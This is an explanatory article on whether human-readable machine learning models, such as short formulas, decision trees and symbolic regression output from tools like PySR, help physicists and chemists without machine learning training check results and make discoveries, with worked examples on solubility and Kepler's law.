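# Whether human-readable machine learning models help physicists and chemists trust results and make discoveries

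## Readable models and the scientists who use them

In machine learning, a program adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs match a set of known examples, and a scientist then applies the function to cases nobody has measured. Physicists and chemists use it to estimate how well a compound dissolves, to sort images from an experiment, or to replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. Many of them are non-specialist users, meaning experts in their own science who apply machine learning without training in it. Reviews and software papers often recommend readable models to these scientists. A readable model is one that a person can write out in full and follow, such as a short formula, a small decision tree or a linear equation. The opposite is a black box, typically a large neural network, whose route from input to output a person cannot follow in practice.

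The advice is based on the hope that scientists can check a readable model before trusting it and may learn something about nature from it. Little of the evidence for either idea comes from studies of non-specialist users.

### Training, readable models and black boxes

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that returns a prediction for an input. Training, or fitting, uses past measurements to determine numbers in the function called parameters. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is a model with one fitted parameter, the constant G, and a neural network is a model with a great many. The three physicists take as an axiom that the two differ only in size.

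A small case from chemistry shows what training involves. Delaney (2004), in *ESOL*, wanted to estimate how much of a compound dissolves in water from its structure alone. He had 2,874 measured solubilities and nine properties of each molecule. His method, linear regression, multiplies each property by a coefficient, adds up the products, compares the sum with the measured value for every compound, and settles on the coefficients that make the squared errors smallest overall. Four properties earned a place in the final equation, which appears in DiaDEM's *Solubility*, the documentation of a project that uses it:

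log S = 0.16 − 0.63 × clogP − 0.0062 × (molecular weight) + 0.066 × (rotatable bonds) − 0.74 × (aromatic share)

Here S is the solubility in moles per litre, and clogP is a calculated measure of how much more readily the molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. Rotatable bonds are simply counted, and the aromatic share is the fraction of non-hydrogen atoms in aromatic rings. For a molecule with a clogP of 2, a weight of 200, three rotatable bonds and half its non-hydrogen atoms aromatic, the sum is about −2.5, which means a solubility of roughly 0.003 moles per litre. A chemist can do this on paper, and can see from the equation alone that one extra unit of clogP cuts the predicted solubility to about a quarter.

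A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of questions. Each branching point compares one property with a threshold, and each end point holds a prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review, lists early uses in ceramics, polymers and alloys, and warns that single trees often overfit, reproducing quirks of a small dataset that do not recur in new data. A well-known tree came from Haverford College, where the chemist Alexander Norquist and his colleagues make crystals called vanadium selenites. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reported that they gathered nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work in his laboratory, many of them unpublished failures. A model trained on these records then recommended new reactions, of which 89 percent succeeded, against 78 percent for experienced chemists, according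 to ChemistryViews. The team also turned the results into a tree for use at the bench, with questions such as whether sodium is present and whether the pH is above or below 3, according to Futurism's *Past Failures*.

The third kind of readable model is a formula that does not have to be a sum or a set of questions. The usual example is Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two masses is G times their product, divided by the square of the distance r between them. Gambhir and colleagues point out that a reader can tell from the form alone that the law allows closed orbits whatever the value of G, and that it fails as r approaches zero, where the force would become infinite.

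Readability does not depend strictly on the number of parameters. In *Learning simple heuristic rules for classifying materials based on chemical composition*, Ma and Soljačić (2025) fitted a rule to 4,898 materials that assigns one number to every chemical element. To classify the compound LiCa₂Mg, a reader looks up the three elements' numbers, weights them by each element's share of the atoms (a quarter, a half and a quarter), and adds them. A positive result predicts a metal. The full table has dozens of entries, but each prediction uses only a handful. In an ensemble of decision trees, a person can follow any single tree, but a prediction that sums hundreds of them takes too long to follow. Gambhir and colleagues rank such ensembles as only "somewhat interpretable".

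Neural networks are harder to read. *Modeling Physico-Chemical ADMET Endpoints with Multitask Graph Convolutional Networks* describes one that predicts solubility, the same property as Delaney's equation, from the graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds. On almost 4,000 compounds kept out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measurements. An older two-variable equation reached 0.75, but on only 105 compounds, so the two results do not show which is better. The network differs from the equation in that nobody can tell from its weights which atoms raised or lowered a prediction, even if the code is entirely open. Gambhir and colleagues compare such models to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output follows from its program but which no human could predict in practice. They treat proprietary models, whose parameters the user cannot even inspect, as a more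 extreme case.

### Interpretability, explainability and post-hoc explanation

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish between interpretability and explainability, two terms that many papers use interchangeably. Interpretability is how well a person can understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. It concerns only structure, so Newton's law would be just as interpretable if G had a different value. Explainability is how well a person can connect what the model has learned to existing knowledge in the scientific field. It concerns content, and has no meaning without earlier knowledge to compare against.

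The two solubility equations show the difference. Delaney's is interpretable, since every term is in plain view, but its 0.066 per rotatable bond is whatever number the regression produced. The older equation is about as easy to read:

log S = 0.5 − 0.01 (melting point − 25) − log P

The melting point is in degrees Celsius, and log P is the measured preference for octanol over water. This equation needed no training. *Prediction of aqueous intrinsic solubility of druglike molecules using Random Forest regression* traces its numbers to thermodynamics. The 0.5 comes from assuming that the compound mixes completely with octanol, and the 0.01 comes from the entropy of melting being nearly the same for many substances. A chemist therefore knows why the equation should work and when it should not, for instance with a compound that carries a charge in water.

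Interpretability without explainability is common. Astronomers, for example, describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with simple curves whose parameters they understand well, but they cannot derive the curves' shape. The reverse is very rare, because a scientist must identify some part or behaviour of a model before relating it to anything else. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026), however, calls a model "interpretable" only if its parts have a meaning in the system under study, which makes explainability part of the definition. Readers have to check which definition a paper uses, because a formula with arbitrary fitted constants can be interpretable under one and not the other.

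To understand a model, researchers can either build it to be readable from the start, as Delaney did, or train a black box and then compute an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. Some of these explanations are scores, such as the Shapley value of an input, which is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Others are pictures, such as a map of the pixels to which an image classifier is most sensitive, or small models fitted to the black box's outputs.

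One weakness of post-hoc explanations, compared with readable models, is that they don't give the exact rule a model follows. A score that ranks the inputs doesn't state the rule, and a small model fitted to a large one matches it only approximately. The Haverford tree is a small model of this kind. It is short enough to read easily, but it summarises another model's results, so a chemist who finds it sensible has checked only the summary. If the chemist used the tree instead of the original model, the tree would itself be a readable model.

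### A physicist and a chemist

Some physicists experiment on Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that they behave as a single wave. Every run destroys the cloud and leaves one image. A dark stripe in the image may be a soliton, a wave that keeps its shape as it travels, or a vortex that looks like a soliton from the side. Experiments produce thousands or tens of thousands of such images, and sorting them becomes the bottleneck.

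*Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) compares two kinds of model for sorting images by which of three types of stripe they show. Neural networks take in the image itself, while an explainable boosting machine uses a few named measurements of the stripe, such as its depth and width. The boosting machine resembles a linear equation with a fitted curve in place of each coefficient, so a physicist can plot every curve and see how each measurement contributed to an answer. The best network reached a balanced accuracy, meaning the share of images sorted correctly averaged over the three types, of 87.0 percent. The boosting machine reached 92.2 percent, and 94.3 percent when trained with extra examples of the rarest type.

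Part of that lead probably comes from the set-up, because the type labels came from an earlier classifier that used the same kind of stripe measurements as the additive model, while the network used only pixels. Spielman and Zwolak also didn't tune their networks. Whatever the scores, the additive model's curves are useful. The curve for the stripe's position along the cloud is nearly flat, as it should be, because position has no bearing on the type of excitation. A physicist with no training in machine learning could make that check by eye, though Spielman and Zwolak, who made it here, know the methods well.

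Particle physics gives a clearer picture of how much training a physicist typically has. In *Results of the analysis of survey for young scientists on training quality*, Borca, Jiménez Peña and colleagues (2026) questioned 174 people, mostly students and postdoctoral researchers in the large collaborations at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Only 2 percent said they needed no machine learning in their work, and 6 percent were satisfied with what they knew. About two thirds had taught themselves or learned from colleagues, and 9 percent had learned at a dedicated school. Most used software libraries for neural networks, which are black boxes, and fewer used packages without neural networks. Because the respondents chose to answer a survey about training, they may be keener on it than most physicists.

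Norquist, the Haverford chemist, knew the reactions, and according to Haverford College he worked with Sorelle Friedler, a specialist in machine learning. Chemists without such a collaborator may turn to software. MIT News' *New machine-learning application to help researchers predict chemical properties* presented ChemXploreML, a free desktop program from MIT's chemistry department that predicts boiling points, melting points and similar properties without requiring users to program. *A Machine Learning Pipeline for Molecular Property Prediction using ChemXploreML* (Marimuthu and McGuire, 2025) describes how the program first converts each molecule into a list of numbers, then passes the list to a standard learning algorithm. Its scores reach 93 percent for one property, the critical temperature. Non-specialists can easily get predictions this way, but the predictions are not readable, because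 the numbers in the list are not quantities a chemist would recognise, such as molecular weight.

### The claim as a chain of five steps

The hope that readable models lead to discovery has a historical pattern behind it. Johannes Kepler worked through decades of Tycho Brahe's observations and found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's radius. Isaac Newton then used that relation on the way to his law of gravitation. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, cites the episode as the reason for automating Kepler's part with symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits data. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, set out what should follow: since people can "in principle" read the resulting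 equations, scientists can test them against theory and may find unknown connections between variables. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, expect much the same of interpretable models in general, and add that they help in finding errors. Put together, the claim has five steps:

1. A search finds a formula that fits the data.
2. A person can read the formula.
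3. Reading it exposes errors, such as an absurd value at some extreme.
4. The formula gets a physical meaning, because a scientist can tie its terms to a process or principle.
5. New knowledge follows.

Gambhir and colleagues offer an imaginary case that runs through all of these steps. Suppose a search on gravitational data returns the potential energy V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³, where M and m are the two masses and α is a fitted constant. Newton would recognise the first term. He could see that the second fades at large distances, leaving his own law, and dominates at small ones. But he could not tell from the formula whether the search had kept a needless term, the model was untrustworthy, or his theory was incomplete. Only a physicist after Einstein could complete the fourth step, because general relativity puts a term of that form into the equation for a planet's orbit.

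Trust depends on the first three steps: the search must produce a formula, the scientist must be able to read it, and reading it must reveal what is wrong. Discovery depends on all five. This follows Gambhir and colleagues, who hold that interpretability is necessary to check and trust a result, and explainability to call it a discovery. They argue from the practice of physics and report no experiment on users. They make an exception for fast stand-ins for a known simulation, where they accept a black box if someone checks it carefully against the original.

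Each step can fail separately. Bartlett and colleagues, who favour the method, warn that it can produce expressions that are mathematically correct but physically meaningless. Such a formula fails at the fourth step, but a chemist who only wants a solubility estimate may never notice or need to. A failure at the second or third step is more serious for a non-specialist user, because people tend to trust a formula that looks simple, whether or not anyone has read it properly.

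## Why interpretability is said to matter for users who are not machine learning specialists

Advice to prefer readable models often starts from a worry that scientists lack training in machine learning. In *Scientific AI in Materials Science*, DeCost, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues (2020) note that materials science degrees require few courses in statistics or programming, and that established scientists may feel unprepared to supervise students who use machine learning. Such scientists may trust a result naively or dismiss it out of hand. DeCost and colleagues write from experience and report no survey. Their remedy includes models that output a simple decision tree or physically meaningful equations, because experts can apply their own knowledge to them. One of their examples is the Haverford tree.

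Advocates give three reasons why this should help: the scientist can check the model, pass it on to others, and learn from it.

### Checking a model with field knowledge

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training. Good scores on these tests are now almost routine, according to *Interpretability of machine-learning models in physical sciences* (Ghiringhelli, 2021). But the test examples usually resemble the training data, and scientists often want predictions for substances or conditions that don't. When there are no measurements to check a prediction against, they need some other reason to believe it.

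A specialist might look for that reason in the training code. A scientist who can't do that still knows how the answer should behave. It should have the right units, approach known values at the extremes, and stay finite where the real quantity does. If the model is a short formula, the scientist can check it against these expectations directly. In the imaginary gravity formula, for example, the extra term α/r³ has to be an energy, so α must have units of energy times volume. If α is positive, the term pushes the two masses apart at short range, and a physicist can ask whether this happens.

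Gambhir and colleagues point out that the formula for Newton's law makes it plain that the law fails near zero distance, which would be unclear in a less interpretable model. A physicist could find this failure in a neural network only by trying very small distances.

The argument assumes that the formula is short enough to check. Ghiringhelli says a reader must be able to follow each step from input to output (simulatability) and give each part a meaning, such as the sign and size of a coefficient (decomposability). He also notes that neither ability has an agreed measure. Linear equations are the standard example of a readable model, but Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that linear equations with thousands of coefficients are no longer clear. They want quantitative evidence from anyone who claims that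 a model is easier to interpret.

Reading a model can also mislead scientists. Gambhir and colleagues warn that when a model relies on the inputs a scientist expected, this shows only that it agrees with the scientist's prior beliefs, and it may still be wrong. They advise scientists to decide beforehand what finding would make them reject the model, much as experimenters hide their results from themselves until the analysis is fixed.

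### Trust through testing

Many scientists trust instruments they could not build or explain. The philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder (2026) apply this point to machine learning in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, citing Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings.

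In a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, more than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a neural network trained on their work then found 2,487 more in the full archive. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of these, or about two thirds. They could discard the rest without examining how the network worked, because an expert can recognise a trail by eye.

Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for this kind of trust. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable cases, and users should keep track of any bias that design choices introduce. The model should first succeed on problems that other methods have already solved, and its results on new problems should agree with those of independent methods. Non-specialists can meet some of these conditions fairly easily, because comparing predictions with known answers takes more knowledge of the field than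 of algorithms. Testing a model is therefore a serious alternative to reading it for the non-specialists whom interpretability is meant to help.

Published tests of machine learning models are often weak. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of environmental studies in which 37.8 percent did not compare their model with any other machine learning method. They also cite a survey of 76 papers on fluid equations, 79 percent of which claimed to beat standard methods after comparing against weak versions of them. A scientist who adopts a black-box model because of its published score may therefore be relying on a poor test.

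Even good tests can only check a model against the available data. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 percent. Versions trained on one family of simulations failed on another, and because the network was opaque, nobody could easily tell why. Researchers discovered the failure because they had a second family to test on. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, where modellers can check a model against the past decade but want to know how much ice will be gone by 2100. They recommend estimating every source of uncertainty, and list explaining the model as the last of sixteen recommendations. They concede that one source, an error in the model's basic structure, is hard to estimate. A physicist might spot that kind of error by reading a formula, so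 the case for readable models is strongest where a model has to extrapolate.

Opacity can also make it hard to find out why a model failed a test. Doboszewski and Elder discuss simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which astronomers compared with eleven observed properties. None of the simulations matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test in longer runs. Astronomers could not tell whether the physics, the numerical method or one of the observations was at fault. The simulations used no machine learning, and physicists had written every equation, so readable equations do not guarantee that anyone can follow a large calculation based on them.

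### Where black boxes are acceptable

Scientists need readable models least where they already have a theory they trust. Gambhir and colleagues accept black boxes as fast substitutes for known simulations, and also where the true function is too complicated for any short formula. For example, nobody expects to write the full predictions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, using elementary functions.

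Some physicists already accept black boxes. Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics*, summarise a discussion among more than 20 physicists who use AI in their research. They write that physics traditionally rejects black boxes, but that researchers who solve the Schrödinger equation for many interacting particles mainly want an efficient numerical answer, not a formula for the wave function. These researchers also have a good way to compare black boxes. By a standard theorem of quantum mechanics, no trial wave function can have a lower energy than the true ground state, so the black box that gives the lower energy is closer to the true energy.

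A chemist who predicts the solubility of new compounds has no such theorem, and usually no exact theory to compare with. The chemist's choice between reading the model and testing its predictions depends on how many independent measurements are available.

### Passing a model on

A short formula is easy to publish and reuse. Delaney's solubility equation has five fitted numbers, so another chemist can copy it and, given a way to calculate clogP, get the same predictions. Gambhir and colleagues argue more generally that when a model comes with little documentation, its users can more easily work out what it does and what its outputs mean if it is interpretable. Simple formulas also run fast. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists turn complicated classifiers into smaller ones for the trigger, the system that decides within moments which collisions to record.

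But scientists can share black-box models too. Gambhir and colleagues treat access, open code, documentation and reproducibility as separate from the simplicity of a model's mechanism. Jakeman and colleagues ask researchers to release trained models, data and the scripts that produced the results. With these, another group can rerun a neural network exactly. If a formula is published without its data, others can repeat the predictions but not the fit. The formula's advantage is convenience, which probably matters more to a chemist who does not program.

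For *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven data scientists and six subject matter experts at a large pharmaceutical company to study how people explain models to colleagues outside data science. The experts said that presentations of models overwhelmed them and discouraged them from asking questions. They could not judge from error scores alone whether a model suited their needs, and common technical charts could add to the confusion.

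This supports the view that accuracy figures are not enough. It gives less support to readable models, because better presentation was what helped. Experts felt more able to ask questions and judge risks after seeing annotated charts and concrete examples. They worked in drug safety monitoring, quality assurance, finance and commercial roles, and most of them used regression models regularly. Physicists and chemists may find equations easier to read than these experts did.

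### Learning from a model

Wetzel and colleagues take the aim of science to be understanding. If an oracle predicted every measurement perfectly but gave no explanation, scientists would still ask why the predictions came out as they did. One sign that scientists understand a theory is that they can foresee its consequences without doing the full calculation. People can do this with a short formula but not with a large neural network, so a readable model should bring more understanding.

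Ghiringhelli adds that most machine learning methods are built to ignore measurements that do not fit, whereas in the physical sciences one such measurement may show that a different mechanism is at work. A chemist who has a simple rule, and knows the range where it should hold, can see which compound breaks it and ask why. This takes little knowledge of algorithms, because recognising a term in a formula or finding an exception interesting depends on expertise in the field.

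Understanding a model need not lead to understanding nature, as Wetzel and colleagues themselves say, and this is the weak point in the case for interpretability. Doboszewski and Elder discuss a related argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, that the obstacle to understanding is missing evidence that the model corresponds to the thing it describes, rather than the model's complexity. On that view, a formula with arbitrary fitted constants may explain no more than a neural network does. Conversely, cosmologists may learn from a black box they use alongside simulations whose physics they know. In particle physics, Gambhir and colleagues say that machine learning has helped physicists make measurements they could not otherwise have made, but that interpreting a model has "not yet" explained anything new.

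### Rudin's case and the dispute over accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known case for models that are readable from the start. Her examples come mainly from courts, hospitals and power companies. She argues that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, the user does not know which tenth of the cases it gets wrong. She sees no reason to accept that risk when a readable model predicts equally well.

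Wetzel and colleagues argue that an approximate account of a black-box model can still bring insight, because scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that they know to be false. Such an account helps scientists look for ideas, but it doesn't help them decide whether to believe a particular prediction.

Rudin's argument depends on readable models being equally accurate, and she calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy for interpretability. She writes that the gap is often negligible, particularly for data that come as tables of meaningful quantities. Even in image recognition, where deep learning has a clear lead, she holds that researchers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. In one project, her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On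 a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from showing simple models to the power engineers, whose comments helped the team correct the data. The engineers were in much the same position as a non-specialist scientist, except that they had a machine learning team to build the models and act on their comments.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models are often nearly as accurate as complicated ones. Random noise in the data makes complicated models overfit, so analysts do better with a simpler class of models. Many models in that class then score about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Among so many good models, some are likely to be simple.

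Noise in measurements can hide the difference in accuracy between a simple model and a more complex one. Suppose measurements of solubility scatter around a smooth curve by 0.5 log units, and a straight line runs 0.1 units away from that curve everywhere. The typical error of the curve is 0.50, and that of the line is √(0.5² + 0.1²), or 0.51. Few chemists would give up the line for an improvement of 0.01. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, cites comparisons on tabular data going back to 1993 as evidence that simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones.

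Rudin concedes that the effect may be weaker when the data have little noise, as in recognising objects in images, where large neural networks dominate. This matters in physics and chemistry because, although laboratory measurements are noisy, a deterministic simulation always returns the same output for the same input, so a complicated model can keep improving on a simple one. Scientists need readable models least for simulations, if all they want is a fast copy. The hard case is precise data from a system nobody has a theory for, where a short formula can match a neural network only if the system happens to follow a short rule.

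Doboszewski and Elder report that physicists disagree about whether interpretability reduces performance. Three authors writing about the Large Hadron Collider expected that it generally would, while an astronomical study found that machine learning produced catalogues of similar quality to those from established methods. Part of the disagreement is over terminology. Gambhir and colleagues claim a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, meaning the range of functions a model can represent. A neural network can represent more functions than a short formula, but the extra range improves predictions only if the data require it. Gambhir and colleagues recommend the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough, which is close to Rudin's position.

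Accuracy also depends on which readable model a user chooses. In a linear equation, a risk can only rise or fall steadily with age, while an additive model, which fits a curve to each input, can show it falling and then leveling off. Older methods for building decision trees choose one question at a time and may miss a better tree of the same size, which newer algorithms can find in seconds or minutes. Rudin complained in 2018 that software toolkits offered little support for interpretable methods. A non-specialist who tries only a linear equation and an older tree-building method may therefore see a loss of accuracy that a specialist could avoid.

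Doboszewski and Elder reply that building a readable model as accurate as a black box takes considerable subject expertise, and therefore the specialist's time. Rudin's own conditions support this, because she assumes meaningful inputs and a scientist who refines the data after each reading. Someone also has to choose which properties the model may use and, in a search for formulas, which mathematical operations it may combine and how heavily to penalise length. A chemist is well placed to suggest properties, but not necessarily to choose the penalty. Readable models can therefore require more from a non-specialist at the start than a ready-made black box does, even if they require less later.

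### What evidence each argument needs

The claim that readable models help physicists and chemists without machine learning training check results needs to be tested by experiment. Showing that a formula could in principle reveal an error is not enough. Participants would examine a mix of sound models and models with known faults. One group would get readable models, and the other would get black boxes of similar accuracy, with a good set of test results and the same amount of time. The researchers would count the faults each group found and the sound models each group rejected.

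For communication, it would be useful to compare how often other laboratories reproduce the predictions of published formulas and published networks, and how often they apply each outside its proper range. Interviews like those of Suh and colleagues would also help if they included working chemists and physicists and covered readable models.

The argument that scientists can learn from interpretable models needs evidence from cases where a scientist got a new idea from a formula and later experiments confirmed it. Assessing this evidence fairly also requires counting the formulas that led to no such ideas and checking whether a black box with a post-hoc explanation could have suggested the same idea.

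The dispute over accuracy is the easiest to test. Researchers could fit well-tuned models of both kinds to the same chemical and physical datasets, some noisy and some not, and record both the errors and the hours of work. If non-specialists fitted the models with ordinary software, the results would apply directly to the people who receive the advice.

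## How a search turns data into a formula

In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form of the formula, such as Delaney's weighted sum, and the computer finds only the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. It tries combinations of variables, constants and operations, and keeps those that fit the data best. The scientist's settings still affect the result, so two people can get different formulas from the same data.

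### Formulas as trees

The program has to be able to cut formulas up and rejoin the pieces, so most programs store them as trees. *A Perspective on Symbolic Machine Learning in Physical Sciences* (Makke and Chawla, 2025) shows the tree for a·x₁ − x₂. The minus sign is at the top and has two branches. One leads to x₂ and the other to a multiplication sign, which branches into a and x₁. Every branch is itself a complete formula, so the program can replace a·x₁ with any other formula and still have something it can calculate.

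The tree also gives a simple measure of length. PySR, a widely used free program by Miles Cranmer, adds one for each operation, each constant and each appearance of a variable, according to PySR's *Features and Options*. By this count, a·x₁ − x₂ has a complexity of 5. The same function can have different counts depending on how it is written. Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* that x⁴ + x³ takes five operations if only sums, products and squares are available, while the equivalent x²(x² + x) takes four. The count also doesn't measure how hard a formula is to read, since by default a sine adds as much as a plus sign. Users who find sines harder to interpret can make them count for more.

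### Evolving a population

The number of possible formulas grows so fast with length that a program can try all of them only when they are very short. Most programs therefore use genetic programming, which imitates breeding. With the default settings listed in its *API Reference*, PySR keeps 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each. At each step it draws 15 formulas at random from one population, nearly always selects the fittest, and replaces the population's oldest member with an altered copy of the selected formula. Fitness combines accuracy with a penalty on lengths that are already common, which keeps long formulas from filling the populations.

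Most alterations are mutations, small random changes to a single formula. The program may replace a plus sign with a multiplication sign, swap one variable for another, or delete a branch. About three mutations in ten add a symbol. In roughly one step in forty, the program instead performs a crossover, swapping branches between two formulas. Good formulas also occasionally migrate between populations.

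A formula can have the right shape and still fit badly because its constants are wrong. The program tunes the constants of some formulas separately, adjusting them in small steps until the error stops falling. For example, mutation only has to produce "a to some power", and the tuning finds the power.

Genetic programming assumes, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues spell out, that formulas which fit well already contain parts of the right answer. This isn't always true. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *GenSR* that formulas with similar structures can give very different numbers, while cos²x and 1 − sin²x look different but are always equal. A candidate one change away from the right formula may therefore fit poorly, and its poor fit gives no indication that it is close. *GenSR* trains a neural network on about five million artificial pairs of formulas and data to build a map that places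 formulas with similar behavior near each other, then searches that map. Its results depend on how well the artificial formulas resemble the one behind the data.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead sampled small formulas systematically, without favouring any kind. On standard tests, their program recovered known formulas more often than the leading alternatives and was less affected by noise. This search works only for small formulas, so they added a step that first looks for useful combinations of the inputs.

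Because genetic programming is random, two runs on the same data can produce different formulas. PySR repeats a run exactly only if the user fixes the random seed and switches off parallel computing, which makes the search slower.

### Choosing one formula

A search ends with a list of the most accurate formula found at each length. The Pareto front is the set of candidates for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. A person or a rule then has to pick one.

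Suppose a search has data on only Earth, Mars and Jupiter, and looks for a formula that gives a planet's year T from its distance a from the Sun. In units where Earth's distance and year both equal 1, The Astrophysics Spectator lists Mars at a distance of 1.524 with a year of 1.881, and Jupiter at 5.203 with a year of 11.857. The table compares five candidate formulas, with any free constants fitted by least squares except the exponent 1.5, which is exact. The last column shows how each formula does on Saturn, which lies at 9.537 and takes 29.4 years to orbit the Sun.

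| Formula for T | Complexity | Mean squared error | Predicted year of Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| 2.157a | 3 | 1.24 | 20.6 |
| a^1.5 | 3 | 0.000041 | 29.5 |
| 2.631a − 1.863 | 5 | 0.042 | 23.2 |
| 196 / (12.06 − a) − 16.7 | 7 | 0 | 61 |

The straight line in the fourth row is not on the Pareto front, because a^1.5, which is Kepler's law, is shorter and about a thousand times more accurate. The line's error is only 0.03 years for Jupiter but about a quarter of a year for both the Earth and Mars. A reader can also see from its equation that it gives a negative year to any planet closer to the Sun than 0.71 astronomical units, and Mercury lies at 0.387.

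PySR ranks the formulas on the front by a score, which is the drop in the logarithm of the error for each unit of added complexity:

score = −(ln error₂ − ln error₁) / (complexity₂ − complexity₁)

Going from a to a^1.5 adds two symbols and cuts the error from 14.8 to 0.000041, so the score is (ln 14.8 − ln 0.000041) / 2, or about 6.4. Because of the logarithm, the score depends on the factor by which the error falls, whatever the size of the error. If a^1.5 were not a candidate, the step from 2.157a to the straight line would score about 1.7, the highest among the remaining short formulas, and a user might well accept the line.

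The last row shows how a rule for choosing a formula can go wrong. That formula has three adjustable constants, so it passes through all three points with no error apart from rounding. By default, PySR picks the formula with the highest score among those whose error is less than 1.5 times the lowest on the list. Here, that rule rejects a^1.5 and returns the last formula, which gives Saturn a year of 61 years. PySR can also rank by score alone, but the score uses the logarithm of the error, and when the error is almost zero, the result depends on how the computer rounds. The user has to know that three points are too few for a formula with three constants. A reader could still catch the mistake, because the formula becomes infinite at a distance of 12.06, between Saturn and Uranus.

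A real search would also tune the exponent, and on these figures it would return 1.4994. The formula a^1.5 puts Jupiter's year at 11.868, about four days too long. Nearly half of that gap disappears with 11.862, Jupiter's year measured against the stars, and the rest is the effect of Jupiter's own mass, which Kepler's law ignores. Tables also disagree about distances. HyperPhysics' *Planetary Data* gives Saturn's distance as 9.582, which raises the prediction to 29.7 years. A physicist would readily round 1.4994 to 1.5, but a chemist with a new formula and no theory to suggest a round number can't tell so easily whether the fourth digit matters.

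### Operators, inputs and constraints

By default, PySR uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With these operators it can't produce a^1.5, however long the search runs, and it may return the last formula in the table instead. But Bartlett and colleagues warn that allowing too many operators can make the search unmanageable or produce complicated formulas that fit noise, and they advise using knowledge of the field to choose them.

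Some kinds of formula are more common in one field than another, which can guide this choice. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Language of Expression*, extracted formulas from 10,000 papers in each of several sciences. Sines and cosines are common in physics, while the exponential of a ratio is common in chemistry because reaction rates depend on temperature in that way. Huang and colleagues built these frequencies into their search and report that it converged faster and more accurately. The bias hinders the search if the answer doesn't resemble formulas already published in the field.

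A non-specialist can probably contribute most by choosing the inputs. Suppose a force depends on the distance between two particles, but the data contain only their coordinates. Writing that distance as √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) uses 12 of the 30 symbols that PySR allows by default. If the scientist computes the distance beforehand and supplies it as an input, it uses one. PySR can select the most useful inputs automatically before the search, but only from the columns it receives.

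Other settings rule out formulas that a scientist would reject. A user can forbid a cosine inside another cosine, or require exponents to be a single symbol, so that (x + 3)^5.5 is allowed but 5.5^(x + 3) is not. The user can also give PySR the units of the variables, and by default it adds 1,000 to the error of any formula whose units are inconsistent. This check is limited because the fitted constants can have units too. For example, PySR accepts a formula that multiplies a length by a constant in kilograms per metre to get a mass, unless the user requires constants to have no units.

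The measure of error also matters. Squared error is based on absolute misses, so large values dominate, which is why the straight line follows Jupiter so closely but misses Mars by 14 percent. A chemist whose measurements span several orders of magnitude should fit the logarithm or weight each point by its uncertainty. PySR supports weights, but the user has to calculate them from the uncertainties.

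### Choosing from a list of terms

Some methods start with a fixed set of possible terms instead of breeding formulas. SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, was designed for systems that change over time. The user supplies measurements and a library of possible terms. For a mass on a spring, with position x and velocity v, the library might hold 1, x, v, x², xv and v². The program estimates the acceleration at each moment and finds the weighted sum of terms that matches it best. It then deletes every term whose weight is closer to zero than a set threshold, refits the rest, and repeats this until no more terms drop out.

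Suppose the true acceleration is −2x − 0.1v, where −0.1v is friction. A threshold of 0.05 keeps both terms, but a threshold of 0.2 deletes the friction term, and the resulting formula describes a weight that bounces forever. Recording the velocity in millimetres per second instead of metres per second shrinks the friction coefficient to 0.0001, so even the lower threshold deletes it. The user also has to decide how to smooth noisy position measurements before estimating accelerations from them.

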